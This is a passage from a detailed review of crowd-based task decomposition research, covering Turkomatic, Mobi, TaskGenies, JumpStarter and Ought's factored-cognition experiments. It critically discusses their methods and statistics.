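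The thesis reports results for 20 puzzles. Ten were of medium difficulty, with shortest solutions of 12 to 16 moves, and ten were hard, with shortest solutions of 22 to 26 moves. Workers earned five cents a move and could return to a puzzle only after other people had made five moves. Zhang stopped each puzzle after 100 moves if nobody had solved it.

| | Board only | Board, last move and explanation |
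|---|---|---|
| Medium puzzles solved | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard puzzles solved | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average moves, counting unsolved puzzles as 100 | 55.9 | 38.6 |
| Average cost | $2.80 | $1.93 |

A difference this large in the number of moves would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Most of the difference comes from the six puzzles workers failed to solve. The 14 they solved from the board alone took about 37 moves on average, though most of those were medium puzzles.

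The explanations helped most when a worker saw several moves ahead and wrote down the sequence. Later workers sometimes passed good advice on and sometimes replaced it with a better idea. But workers who saw an explanation also saw the previous move, which was useful by itself. When the gap is in a corner, for example, only two moves are possible, and one of them undoes the previous move. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the explanations and how much came from knowing the previous move.

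### A day trip with a time limit and a budget

All four people who wrote the 2011 paper also worked on Mobi, a system that plans day trips without splitting them into subtasks. *Human Computation Tasks with Global Constraints* (Zhang, Law and colleagues, 2012) argues that divide-and-conquer does not suit jobs with global constraints, which are requirements the result must meet as a whole. For instance, an essay may need a consistent tone or a balanced argument, and a trip has to fit the time and money available.

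Suppose a requester wants a day out from 10 am to 6 pm for no more than $100. One worker splits the job into morning, lunch and afternoon, and three others each plan one part.

| Part | Choice | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Art museum | 3 hours | $30 |
| Lunch | Harbour restaurant | 1.5 hours | $40 |
| Afternoon | Boat tour | 3 hours | $45 |
| Travel between them | | 1 hour | $5 |
| Total | | 8.5 hours | $120 |

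Each choice is well within eight hours and $100, so a worker checking any one of them against the requester's limits would find nothing wrong. But the whole day is half an hour too long and $20 too expensive. Having three workers each plan a lunch and then holding a vote would not reveal the problem, because the voters would only be comparing lunches. Travel isn't part of any subtask, and nobody can calculate it until the workers on all three subtasks have chosen their places.

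In PDS, the worker who merges the answers might notice the problem. A one-hour, $20 lunch would bring the day to exactly eight hours and $100 if the café added no travel. But the worker would have to find such a café during a HIT that pays for combining answers.

The worker who splits the task could instead give each part its own limits. After setting aside an hour and $5 for travel, the worker could divide the rest equally, giving each of the three parts 2 hours 20 minutes and about $32. Any three choices within these limits would fit together, but the limits rule out both the museum and the boat tour, even though the day has room for both if lunch is short and cheap.

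Planning the parts in order doesn't solve this either. If each worker knows how much time and money earlier workers have used, the plan can stay within its limits. But the museum, the harbour restaurant and travel leave two and a half hours and $25 for the afternoon, so the plan has no boat tour, which may have been what the requester wanted most.

### How Mobi works

A requester started by describing the trip in ordinary language, with its start and end times and places. The requester could also set numerical requirements for categories they made up, such as at most two museums or at least two hours of "cool artsy things".

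All workers saw and edited the same plan. One side of the screen listed everyone's ideas, including those not in the plan, and the other showed the current itinerary and a map. Workers could add an idea, change somebody else's, or move activities into, out of or within the itinerary. After every change, the software recalculated the schedule, including travel times.

If the itinerary broke a numerical requirement, or was too long or too short for the day, the software added a to-do item at the top of the list of ideas. The item explained the problem and suggested a fix, such as adding a lunch. Workers labelled each activity with the requester's categories, and the software checked the numerical requirements by counting those labels, so a bar mislabelled as a museum would count as a museum.

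Mobi could have detected the extra half hour in the example but not the extra $20, because its numerical requirements covered only activities and hours. A budget had to go in the written description, and workers had to check the plan against it themselves.

### What the to-do list added

Zhang and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers plan day trips in eight American cities using two versions of Mobi, which differed only in whether they showed to-do items. Workers earned 15 cents a HIT and could submit it after any edit, however small. Each trip stayed open for up to four days.

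| Average number of HITs | With to-do items | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Until the plan first met all the requester's numerical requirements | 16.5 | 39.5 |
| Until it also fitted the length of the day | 22.5 | 45.4 |
| To fix a requirement after the plan broke it | 5.6 | 10.5 |

At 15 cents a HIT, meeting the requester's numerical requirements cost about $2.48 with the to-do list and $5.93 without it. All eight final itineraries made with the list met these requirements, but some made without it never met them all. For those, the researchers counted only the HITs up to the end of the experiment, so the real gap in cost is larger.

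Workers kept improving plans after that point, since they could still earn money for it. The New York trip took 64 HITs by 17 workers and cost $9.60. They suggested 35 activities, and the final plan used 11. The Chicago trip took 31 HITs by 15 workers and cost $4.65.

When workers edited an existing idea, it was someone else's 72% of the time. About a third of the changes to itineraries reordered activities, which a worker with only the lunch subtask could not have done. One worker left a note asking, "why are we eating so much dinner?", which someone planning a single meal would have had no reason to ask.

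The experiment tested only the to-do list, because workers in both versions saw the whole itinerary, the map and the travel times. Workers without the list took more than twice as many HITs to meet the numerical requirements. Showing people the whole job was therefore not enough to make them fix its problems quickly. This may help explain why Turkomatic's workers kept rebuilding the landmark list for a road trip even though they could see the whole task tree.

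The results don't show that Mobi was better than using a task tree or having one person plan alone for the same money, because nobody planned these trips in either of those ways.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

In a second study, Zhang and colleagues recruited people from university mailing lists who were about to visit a large American city. They reported results for ten of these requesters, each of whom received $30 for taking part. The requesters rated the planned activities 4.03 out of 5 on average, and all ten thought the itinerary met most or all of their requirements. Seven said they would be likely to use Mobi again. However, the requesters paid nothing for their plans and had no others to compare them with.

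They mostly complained about things they had not mentioned. One found the day far too full, another had not expected to travel so much between uptown and downtown, and a third was too young for a wine activity. The software could not turn these into to-do items because nobody had entered them.

The researchers added two of the complaints as to-do items and reopened the trips. Within a few HITs, workers had removed activities, moved meals to more sensible times and replaced a downtown concert with a Broadway show in midtown. In a task tree, such a request could mean redoing several branches and every merge above them. But a requester still has to look at the plan to find out what is missing, and seven of the ten never changed their instructions or added a note.

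In *Herding the Crowd*, Manikonda, Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) tried to use software to supply some of the missing requirements. Their system, AI-MIX, had a small built-in model of what trips involve. When a worker suggested visiting a place, the software added to-do items for how to get there, the entrance fee and the opening hours. It also checked costs.

They compared this with a version that only checked limits on cost and time, using six of Mobi's cities and paying 20 cents a HIT. After two days, neither version had completed all the to-do items for any city. The version with the extra suggestions had 10.5 open items per HIT, against 3.8 for the other, since each new activity could create several more to-do items. But its average HIT took only 1 minute 26 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 9 seconds. Manikonda and colleagues thought the extra suggestions led to more detailed plans,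 based on their own comparison of the suggestions for New York.

### What a subtask would have to include

Recursive splitting suits a job if any good answer to one part fits with any good answer to the others. This is true of sorting once the list has been divided correctly, and nearly true of CrowdForge's table of cars, where one car's safety record has no effect on another's price. It isn't true of planning the day trip, because choosing a good lunch can rule out a good boat tour.

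Some parts of a job that fails this test may still pass it. Once somebody has chosen the museum, the café and the boat tour and checked that they fit together, other workers can look up tickets, opening hours and directions separately. AI-MIX's extra to-do items were of this kind. But if a worker discovers that the museum is closed that day, somebody has to change the plan for the whole trip.

If workers did split the trip into separate subtasks, the one for lunch would need to look something like this invented example:

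```
Choose a place for lunch.

Whole trip:       10 am to 6 pm, no more than $100
Before lunch:     art museum until 1 pm, $30
After lunch:      boat tour at 3 pm, $45
Travel:           half an hour each way, $5 in total
Left for lunch:   1 hour and $20
Reason:           the requester wants the boat tour most,
                  so keep lunch short
If nothing fits:  say which other choice should change
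```

"Choose a place for lunch" would be enough in a list of independent tasks. Here the worker needs the rest to know what the other parts have already used up and which choices matter most, much as players of the 8-puzzle learned from explanations what the previous player was trying to do. The final line matters because the best solution may be to change another part, and PDS gives workers no way to ask for that.

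These details also have to stay up to date. If someone replaces the boat tour while another worker is choosing lunch, the $20 limit may be wrong before the HIT is finished. Mobi avoids this by recalculating one shared plan after every edit. In a task tree, the software would have to find and update every open subtask that the change affected.

Workers on small HITs may not want to spend time reading all this. *Crowdsourcing General Computation* warned that this kind of collaboration may become impossible if understanding the job takes longer than a worker is willing to contribute. The four Mobi itineraries that the researchers described in detail had 10 to 13 activities, few enough to take in at a glance, but a novel or a large program has too many parts for every worker to read.

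For jobs of that size, Zhang suggests showing workers different levels of detail. Someone working on a story's plot might see a short profile of each character instead of every chapter. Workers might have to write those profiles, guessing which details another worker would need, and the profiles would need updating as the story changed.

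## How well untrained people write plans for others

A Turkomatic job could fail even if workers had split the task well, because they might misread a clear subtask, ignore it, or merge the answers badly. Other researchers studied plan writing by itself. They asked crowd workers for a list of steps or goals, then looked at the list or gave it to the person whose task it was, so nobody had to post the steps as HITs or merge the answers.

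### Breaking a search into goals

People often use a search engine as part of a larger task, such as planning a day in an unfamiliar city. The engine can find a museum's opening hours, but the person first has to think of going to a museum. *Towards Large-Scale Collaborative Planning* (Law and Zhang, 2011) describes CrowdPlan, a system in which crowd workers do this thinking. The user enters an overall aim, or mission. Workers break it into goals, and the system returns search results for each goal.

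Law and Zhang report that users got varied results they could act on and a useful outline of what the mission involved. An ordinary search engine gives good results for a precise query, but the user has to work out which queries to make. The goals were most useful when they included something the user had not thought of.

*TaskGenies* (Kokkalis, Köhn and colleagues, 2013) described many of CrowdPlan's plans as impressive but reported nearly identical steps in some of them. It suggested that a plan may become less coherent when many people each add a little to it. CrowdPlan had tried to prevent duplicates by showing workers the existing steps at the start, as examples of what not to write. A duplicate goal does little damage in a search tool, where the user just sees two similar sets of results, but in a task tree it would start a second branch that the requester has to pay for.

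### Steps for other people's to-do lists

Several experiments have found that people are more likely to do something, such as get a flu shot, if they make a concrete plan for it. The benefit could come from having the steps or from thinking them up. If it comes from thinking them up, a stranger's plan won't help.

Kokkalis and colleagues recruited 280 people in the United States. Each listed ten tasks they hoped to do soon and ten that had been on their to-do list for a while. One group heard nothing more until the end of the study. Another received emails with plans that Mechanical Turk workers had written for their tasks. A third group was emailed at the same times and encouraged to write their own plans. After a week, participants marked the tasks they had finished.

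The group with crowd plans finished 47.1% of their tasks, compared with 40.0% for people encouraged to plan and 37.8% for people who got no emails. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, so reminders alone probably explain little of the gain. But the researchers did not check how many of the people encouraged to plan wrote plans. The experiment therefore shows that getting a stranger's plan works better than being told to write one, but not that it works better than writing one.

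The researchers also broke down the results by task type for the groups with crowd plans and no emails. Participants said which of their tasks were high-level and which were small and well defined. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each task was too vague and whether they would need more context to split it.

| Type of task | Finished with a crowd plan | Finished without | Gain in percentage points |
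|---|---|---|---|
| High-level | 44.3% | 29.7% | 14.6 |
| Small and well defined | 44.9% | 39.6% | 5.3 |
| On the list for a while | 40.6% | 30.5% | 10.1 |
| Planned for the near future | 53.1% | 46.8% | 6.3 |
| Needed more context | 44.7% | 36.5% | 8.2 |
| Did not need more context | 44.7% | 36.1% | 8.6 |
| Too vague | 43.8% | 41.7% | 2.1 |
| Not too vague | 44.8% | 35.6% | 9.2 |

Plans helped most with high-level tasks, where there was something to break down. They made less difference to tasks that were already small.

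Kokkalis and colleagues conclude that plans work best when the person writing them needs little context. One participant who wrote plans for others complained about a task that read only "Plan SOP", which seems too vague for anyone else to plan. But the table supports this conclusion less than it may appear to. The gain for tasks that needed more context was almost as large as the gain for other tasks, and it was not statistically significant because there were fewer of these tasks (352 compared with 1,721). The gain for vague tasks was much smaller, but with only 183 of them, the true effect of a plan could plausibly be anything from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 17.

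A participant also questioned whether missing steps were the problem, writing that people leave tasks on their lists because more urgent ones keep coming up. A plan cannot give anyone more time, but it can make a task easier to start, and sometimes it contains useful information. Another participant, who wanted to practise German, learned from a plan about a nearby group that met weekly to speak it.

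### Getting a usable plan for nine cents

Workers in these experiments earned four cents a HIT, and an accepted plan took 2.2 workers on average, so each plan cost about nine cents before Amazon's commission. Plans for all 20 of a participant's tasks would cost about $1.76. People with crowd plans finished about 1.9 more tasks than people who got no emails, so each extra finished task cost a little under a dollar. One split in Turkomatic, with three candidates and a vote, would cost 65 cents at the prices used earlier.

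The low cost depended on a method called Genies. A worker starts by rating plans for other people's tasks on a scale from −2 to 2. The worker then gets a new task and has to write two steps before the software shows steps that others have written for the same task or a similar one. The worker can copy these, change them or ignore them. The software accepts the first plan whose average over five ratings is high enough, usually 1 or more. Each new worker gives about as many ratings as one decision requires, so the system doesn't have to pay separate voters.

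Unlike a plain vote, this check can reject every plan so far. Raising the required average score to 1.5 produced better plans but took several more HITs. Above 1.8, the process could take extremely long, because for some tasks hardly any plan scored that high.

In another experiment, the researchers compared Genies with three simpler methods on ten people's tasks. In one, workers wrote plans independently. In another, each worker improved the previous worker's plan. In the third, workers wrote a complete plan, rated everyone else's plans for the same task, and could then revise their own. Each method produced 30 plans. One of the researchers rated them all without knowing which method had produced each one. Genies plans scored significantly higher than plans from each of the other methods, whose scores did not differ significantly from one another.

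About a third of the plans from the simpler methods were spam or solved the wrong problem, close to the 30% of poor results that Bernstein and colleagues had estimated for open-ended tasks. One worker, given the task of reading the rest of *The Hidden Reality*, split the task's title into separate words. Rewriting the instructions several times did not get rid of such mistakes. Only a couple of Genies plans had these problems. The researchers think that rating other plans first taught workers what a plan was and made them expect others to check their work.

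The difference would matter a great deal in a task tree. If a third of splits are bad, the chance that five splits are all sound is about 13%, compared with about 71% if 2 in 30 are bad. But this counts only obviously wrong plans. A plan whose steps make sense only if one person does them all would not count as spam, but would still fail in Turkomatic.

Workers' plans also depended on when they saw someone else's. In the method where workers improved each other's plans, the first worker divided the reading of *The Hidden Reality* into weeks, with a few chapters in each. Later workers broke this down into steps such as "Read Chapter 1" and "Read Chapter 2", which made the plan longer but no more useful. When workers saw other plans only after finishing their own, fewer than a third changed anything. Genies showed workers other plans halfway through, and the vast majority used at least one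 step from somebody else. Turkomatic's indented list showed workers the existing tree before they wrote their split, so they had no chance to think independently first.

### Sharing and reusing plans

Paying workers for every plan gets expensive as the number of users grows, so Kokkalis and colleagues also asked users to write plans for each other. They assigned 88 people to a group that did this and another 300 to a group that got no plans. The people with plans finished 55.5% of their tasks, and the others finished 49.9%.

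Each person in the first group received 20 plans but wrote only 7.4 on average. Some wrote few or none, and one wrote 79. Mechanical Turk workers wrote the other 63% of the plans, so the result is weak evidence of how good the plans that users wrote were. People who wrote more plans for others tended to finish fewer of their own tasks, though this explained only about 7% of the variation in how many they finished.

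The researchers then tried giving people old plans. For each new task, software searched about 6,000 tasks that already had plans and picked the one with the most similar wording, taking synonyms into account. It matched "Buy tickets to New York" with "Buy flight tickets", which worked well. But it also matched "Replace speakers in the car" with "get new car", and "Practice accepting my feelings" with "Practice my French".

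Despite such mistakes, the 19 people who got recycled plans finished 56.2% of their tasks, compared with 43.1% for the 20 people who got no plans. Because the groups were so small, the true gain could be from about 1 to 25 percentage points. Participants thought somebody had written the plans for them personally.

Neither of these experiments included a group that received emails without plans, so some of the gain may have come from reminders, even though reminders seemed to do little in the first experiment. This is a particular concern with recycled plans, because a plan for practising French is very unlikely to have helped anyone accept their feelings, but an email reminding them of that task might have.

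### Eighteen functions for revising a document

A stranger can suggest ways to practise German without knowing much about the person who asked. Planning how to respond to a margin comment in a document is much harder, because the planner has to understand the surrounding text. *Creating Better Action Plans for Writing Tasks via Vocabulary-Based Planning* (Kaur, Williams and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people plan these responses better when they can choose steps from a fixed list.

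They made the list by writing plans for 150 comments on academic documents, breaking down each step until going further was no longer useful. They then did the same for 114 comments on Wikipedia articles, which added only one function, fixing spelling, for a total of 18. Other functions included "Add a sentence about [this]" and "List a few things about [this]". The planner chose functions and could fill in the details.

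For the main test, 128 Mechanical Turk workers left 768 comments on 32 incomplete Wikipedia articles. Another 145 workers wrote plans for dealing with these comments, some with the list and others without it. Each planner skimmed an article for ten minutes, did a short training exercise and wrote plans for 12 comments. Each earned $6, or 50 cents a plan, which is over five times the cost of a TaskGenies plan, partly because the pay was better and partly because planners had to read the article first.

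In a smaller study of experts, eight mentors at a large technology company each left 12 comments on a draft paper by their intern. They then wrote plans for all their comments, once without the list and again with it at least a day later.

| | Workers without the list | Workers with the list | Mentors without the list | Mentors with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per plan | 120 seconds | 87 seconds | 96 seconds | 91 seconds |
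| Median time per plan | 83 seconds | 57 seconds | 74 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Average number of steps | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |

The differences for workers were statistically significant, but those for mentors were not. Workers with the list also said they worked less hard at planning and felt less insecure and annoyed. The two groups of workers did not differ significantly on the other three questions about effort. Mentors found planning about equally demanding with and without the list.

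Some of the workers' gain may have come from their training. Both groups saw the same example plans, but only the group with the list wrote a practice plan and then saw the researchers' answer. The same practice might have made the other group faster and less anxious too. The order of the mentors' two sessions should also have favoured the list, because they used it second, after planning for every comment once, but they saved only five seconds per plan with it.

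Kaur and colleagues treat more steps as a sign of a better plan. That is reasonable if the extra steps help an author get started, but Turkomatic's voters also liked detailed splits, and the requester had to pay for every extra line. The kind of steps people wrote is a more useful measure. Two of the researchers classified the steps for 200 of the Wikipedia comments and all 96 of the mentors' comments. With the list, the share of mechanical steps, which need little thought or context, was about 20 percentage points higher for workers and 26 points higher for mentors. The share of steps that someone with little knowledge of the subject could do rose by about 19 points for workers and 25 for mentors.

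The researchers judged the plans without anyone carrying them out. A step can look easy to hand over but leave out what the next person needs. Some workers took a function from the list without filling it in and wrote "Add a sentence here", which a stranger could not follow. Others wrote an equally small step that a stranger could follow, because it said what the sentence should be about, such as a particular detail of the Biscari massacre that the article's summary had to cover.

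### What readers preferred

The researchers also asked 300 Mechanical Turk workers to rank how helpful they found the original comment, the plan without the list and the plan with it. Three workers ranked these for each of 100 Wikipedia comments. The interns did the same for their mentors' comments. In both studies, people most often ranked the original comment last.

They disagreed about which plan was better. The plans without the list often ranked higher, while the plans with it were spread fairly evenly across first, second and third place. This may be because only some planners filled in the details.

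The list worked least well for early drafts, and six of the eight interns' papers were at an early stage. One mentor had written that they might fold the related work section into the introduction. The plan from the list was to delete the section, which turned a suggestion into an order. All 18 functions described changes to the text, so a mentor could not use them to tell an intern to think about what the paper was meant to show. Another intern liked having a plan for an ambiguous comment but wanted to ask the mentor what the comment meant.

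### Knowing too little or too much

Crowd workers may write poor plans because they don't know enough about the task, while experts may omit steps so familiar that they no longer notice them. Kaur and colleagues call what experts know without noticing tacit knowledge. A mentor who writes "tighten the argument", for example, may know which sentences to cut and assume that the intern does too. Replacing crowd workers with experts therefore supplies the missing context but can leave the instructions just as incomplete.

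A list of functions helps planners with tacit knowledge by reminding them of steps they might otherwise skip, but it can't supply context they don't have. It also works only for jobs that reuse the same few steps, such as editing. A general-purpose system like Turkomatic would need a different list for each kind of job, and writing those lists would bring back much of the design work the system was meant to avoid.

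TaskGenies handled missing context by letting users reject a plan and say why. The software added the reason to the task description for the next worker. This takes less effort than having every user write a full description at the start, because only those who receive a bad plan have to explain anything. But the user has to read the bad plan first, and in a task tree other workers might already have acted on it.

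### Plans that their owners will follow

It is easier to write a plan for the person who will carry it out than to write subtasks for strangers. Suppose that somebody wants to practise German and gets this invented plan:

```
1. Find a conversation group near you.
2. Choose an evening when you are free.
3. Go to a meeting and introduce yourself.
```

The owner knows where they live and when they are free, so the plan can omit both. None of these steps would work as a separate HIT. A worker given the first would not know which city to search, and only the owner could do the third.

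A bad step also takes the owner only a few seconds to read, whereas a bad subtask in Turkomatic costs the requester money and produces an answer that somebody has to merge.

Many of Turkomatic's bad splits were to-do lists for one person. The TaskGenies results suggest that crowd workers can write such lists quite well, so part of Turkomatic's problem was that it needed a less familiar kind of plan. Kokkalis and colleagues imagined a later system that would also carry out some of the steps, with online workers planning a conference trip, for example, or friends changing the oil in a car. They did not test this, and the plans would have had to include details that task owners could supply for themselves when doing the work.

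### Plans from language models

In 2018, Kaur and colleagues wrote that software could not yet break down tasks fully by itself, partly because it did not understand language well enough. *JumpStarter* (Wang, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, to break down tasks. Lydia Chilton worked on both *JumpStarter* and TurKit.

JumpStarter first prompts the user for context. If a user wants to apply for a PhD in natural language processing, it requests their CV, the universities they are considering and whether they have letters of recommendation. Users can skip questions they can't answer yet. The model then suggests a list of subtasks. When the user opens one, such as identifying possible programmes, the software checks whether it is specific enough to act on. If not, it recommends splitting the subtask again, but the user can start on it anyway. When a subtask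 is ready, the model selects the relevant context and writes a first draft, such as an email asking for a recommendation. Users can save a draft as context for later subtasks.

The result is a task tree much like Turkomatic's, except that the person who wants the job done decides when to stop splitting, and has a good reason to stop because more subtasks mean more to read. Tools that use language models still risk splitting tasks endlessly. Wang and colleagues tried MagicTodo, an online AI tool that breaks down tasks layer by layer, and found that it had trouble producing a sensible level of detail. They point out that a task can always be split into trivial steps, such as opening a browser.

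JumpStarter produced better plans and drafts when it gathered context than when it did not. People who used it also had a lower mental load and worked more efficiently than people using ChatGPT. Both tests compared ways of using a language model, so they don't show whether a model plans better than a crowd worker. To test that, researchers could give some people a model's plan and others a stranger's, then count the tasks they had finished a week later, as in the TaskGenies experiments. The JumpStarter tests also used GPT-4 Turbo, which is much weaker than the models of 2026.

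Language models also write plans that they carry out themselves. *A-MapReduce* (2026) describes a search system in which a managing agent (a language model that can use software tools) sends batches of lookups to search agents. Each search agent is instructed to split its work into independent goals and pursue them in parallel. If one approach to a goal fails, the agent tries another, and it finishes only when it has dealt with every goal.

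CrowdPlan's workers also split a broad search into separate goals, but they wrote those goals for someone else. A search agent pursues its own goals, so it can word them loosely and still interpret them. The managing agent delegates work, but each lookup is for a particular fact about a particular thing, like a cell in CrowdForge's table of cars, so there is little context to pass on.

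## Factored cognition compared with the crowd experiments

Factored cognition needs plans whose steps make sense to people who know almost nothing else about the job, whereas people who wrote plans for someone's to-do list could leave out whatever the owner already knew. In 2018, Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, began testing whether groups of people could solve hard problems using factored cognition.

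### Fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes at a computer, a person can look up facts, do calculations and answer many questions, but can't learn enough about an unfamiliar field of physics to answer a technical question about it. Suppose this person can hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. The copies are just as capable and motivated. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but they work so fast that the person gets their answers immediately.

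If each copy also has 100 assistants, the group has 10,101 members and about 2,500 hours of working time, which is more than a year of full-time work. Another round brings the total to about 250,000 hours. But nobody in the group works for longer than 15 minutes, so the extra hours help only if people can cut the problem into pieces that small.

Ought tested whether small reasoning steps can add up to good answers on hard questions because iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, depends on it. In this proposal, a careful person answers questions with the help of assistants, and developers train an AI system to give similar answers much faster. The person then uses copies of that AI as assistants to answer harder questions, and those answers become the training material for the next AI. The hope is that the AI grows more capable while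 people can still supervise the small steps behind its answers. Ought ran its tests with people because the AI systems of the time could not do open-ended reasoning.

The idealised version is called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", a name that contains itself just as the tree does:

```
HCH(question):
    a person reads the question
    as often as needed:
        the person asks a subquestion
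        HCH(subquestion) returns an answer
    the person answers the question
```

Researchers use HCH as a model of what Christiano's method would produce with unlimited computing power. They can then ask separately whether HCH would be safe to rely on and whether a trained AI would behave like it. Like Turkomatic's price-divide-solve procedure (PDS), HCH applies one short rule at every level. But in HCH the same person asks the subquestions and combines the answers, and can choose the second subquestion after reading the answer to the first. PDS gives these steps to different workers, and the list of subtasks is complete before anyone starts on them.

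### Fifty hours of divided reading

Ought built a web app called Mosaic to try factored cognition with people. Each question had its own workspace, where a participant could take notes, ask subquestions or give an answer. Other participants answered the subquestions in separate workspaces.

Mosaic let people use pointers, labels that stand for longer text, because a short question cannot contain a whole book. Someone could ask "Do #1 and #2 make the same argument?", with each number standing for a passage of an essay. The next person could open the passages, or leave them unopened and pass the labels on.

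Mosaic also gave each workspace a time budget, which participants could spend themselves or pass down to subquestions. With 15 minutes, for example, someone might work for three and give four minutes to each of three subquestions. If everyone has to spend at least one minute, the tree can't grow beyond 15 workspaces. The budget guarantees that the decomposition stops, but not that it produces an answer. PDS doesn't limit the size of the tree in this way.

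In principle, questions and answers are enough to carry out any computation. Derek Elkins, a research engineer at Ought, demonstrated this with the lambda calculus, a minimal language that can express any computer program. After he worked through two small programs by answering questions, the software had stored enough steps to run every other program in the language by itself. For most real questions, the difficulty is thinking of the right subquestions.

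In late 2018, Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions, about one a week. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which studies risks from AI) and similar organisations. In all but one session, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. They usually had 90 seconds per workspace.

One person could answer such a question in 5 to 10 minutes. Groups that divided the work needed at least an hour or two of elapsed time, 6 to 24 times as long, and finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. That may be right, but it would only have shown that a group could answer, more slowly, questions that each member could answer alone. Ought described the sessions as exploratory and judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly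 easy nor surprisingly hard".

The 90-second limit also made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much text went in and out of a workspace, for example to 400 characters. To save time, it added "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit who directly answered the subquestions that seemed easiest to divide. This left the others free to work on the harder parts. But a correct final answer that relied on an oracle doesn't show that small pieces of work were enough, because the oracle may have guessed wrong about which parts other people could have divided.

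Participants also needed shared habits about, for example, whether to use all their time or return what they couldn't use well. Ought concluded that it needed a fairly stable group that could practise and compare strategies, which Turkomatic's workers had no opportunity to do.

### Ten-minute turns on a puzzle

In Ought's other app, Relay, participants took turns on a mathematical programming puzzle, each working for ten minutes and leaving notes for the next person. They did not have to split the puzzle into parts. The puzzles came from the website Project Euler. One puzzle on the site is to find the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of its digits are cubes.

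In all, 98 people signed up and took 281 turns on 40 puzzles, for about 47 hours of work. They solved four of the puzzles. Only 25 puzzles had at least five turns, and even among those the success rate was at most 16%.

The average puzzle received about 70 minutes of work in total. Without knowing how many of the same puzzles one person could solve with 70 minutes on each, we can't tell how much the handovers reduced the number solved, because the puzzles may simply have been hard.

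The setup resembles Zhang and colleagues' 8-puzzle experiment, in which each worker made one move and the groups that passed on explanations solved all 20 puzzles. In an 8-puzzle, the next player can use the changed board without understanding how it came about. But after ten minutes on a Project Euler puzzle, a person may have only a half-formed idea, which others can't use unless the notes explain it. Critics of factored cognition repeat one participant's recollection that people spent most of their turns catching up, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. If that was typical, shared work contributed little even to the four successes.

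### From producing answers to checking them

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people divide a task to having them divide the work of checking an answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Interesting tasks had needed extremely large decomposition trees. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku puzzle. If an expert or an AI can already produce good answers, people only need to recognise them, not rebuild them from small steps. Developers training an AI also need a way to tell which of two answers is better, and examples of good work don't provide that by themselves.

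The first of these experiments was a game about music reviews. A judge had to decide what a critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts read the whole review and proposed different answers. One was honest and the other tried to mislead the judge, though neither could invent quotes. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. The experts also gave competing answers to each question, and a new judge chose between them in the same way.

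If every judge asks six questions, a tree with three levels contains 258 questions. One tree, which Ought called an extreme example, ran for over two months without reaching a decision, and in that time 22 people worked on 195 assignments covering 42 subquestions. Ought changed the rules so that the two experts agreed on one path to explore and conceded the rest. This would reduce the 258 questions to at most 18.

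Ought had expected good ways of questioning the experts to emerge as people played. Participants found some tactics, but many suited only the rules of the game or album reviews. Ought decided that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, had to concentrate on developing strategies. Ought's participants played repeatedly and got feedback, while a Mechanical Turk worker who split one task for 20 cents and moved on had a much smaller chance of discovering a good general method.

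### Judging arguments about films one step at a time

In its next experiment, Ought (2020) stopped letting judges choose the questions. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine the argument.

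Each judge saw only one step, such as a subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and estimated how likely the step was to hold. At least four people judged each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 complete arguments.

| | Claim alone | Claim and quotes | Claim, subclaims and quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
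| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of about 51%. With the longest arguments, the judges accepted ten true claims and one false one. Chance alone would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time if Ought had fixed its pass mark beforehand. But Ought chose the pass mark, and the way of combining several people's judgments, after seeing the data. Two other settings it reported for the same arguments gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. The results suggest that the method can catch some false claims, but they don't show how well it would do on new ones or whether adding subclaims helped.

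When one weak step is enough to reject an argument, longer sound arguments are more likely to be wrongly rejected. The longest arguments averaged 4.2 steps. If mistakes were independent, accepting 42% of the true claims would mean each sound step passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, an argument with 20 sound steps would pass less than 2% of the time. Ought hopes deeper trees will eventually do better than shallow ones, which is possible if smaller steps are much easier to judge. A Turkomatic tree must meet the same condition to stop growing.

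Many of the steps were still hard. Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted under one setting, and in eight cases the judges had failed to notice that important evidence was missing. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotes, and no single quote showed the gap.

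In another argument, the false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotes shown to the judges, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", meaning to insult them as immature adults. Turkomatic's workers similarly misread "chairs" as furniture and searched IKEA instead of looking for heads of university departments. The judges' mistake was easier to understand, since the evidence about the characters' ages was spread across a review they couldn't read, whereas Turkomatic's workers could have checked the original request.

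After this, Ought moved on to forecasting and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. Ought argued that people should supervise the steps of an AI's reasoning instead of its final results. By 2022, it was publishing tools for programs that divide work among calls to a language model.

### Comparing the designs

The table compares Turkomatic with Mosaic, the closest of Ought's systems, and with the film experiment.

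| | Turkomatic, 2012 | Mosaic, 2018 | Film arguments, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to split | A worker who answers the price question | The participant working on the question | An expert, before judging begins |
| Depth | No limit | Limited by the time passed down | At most two levels |
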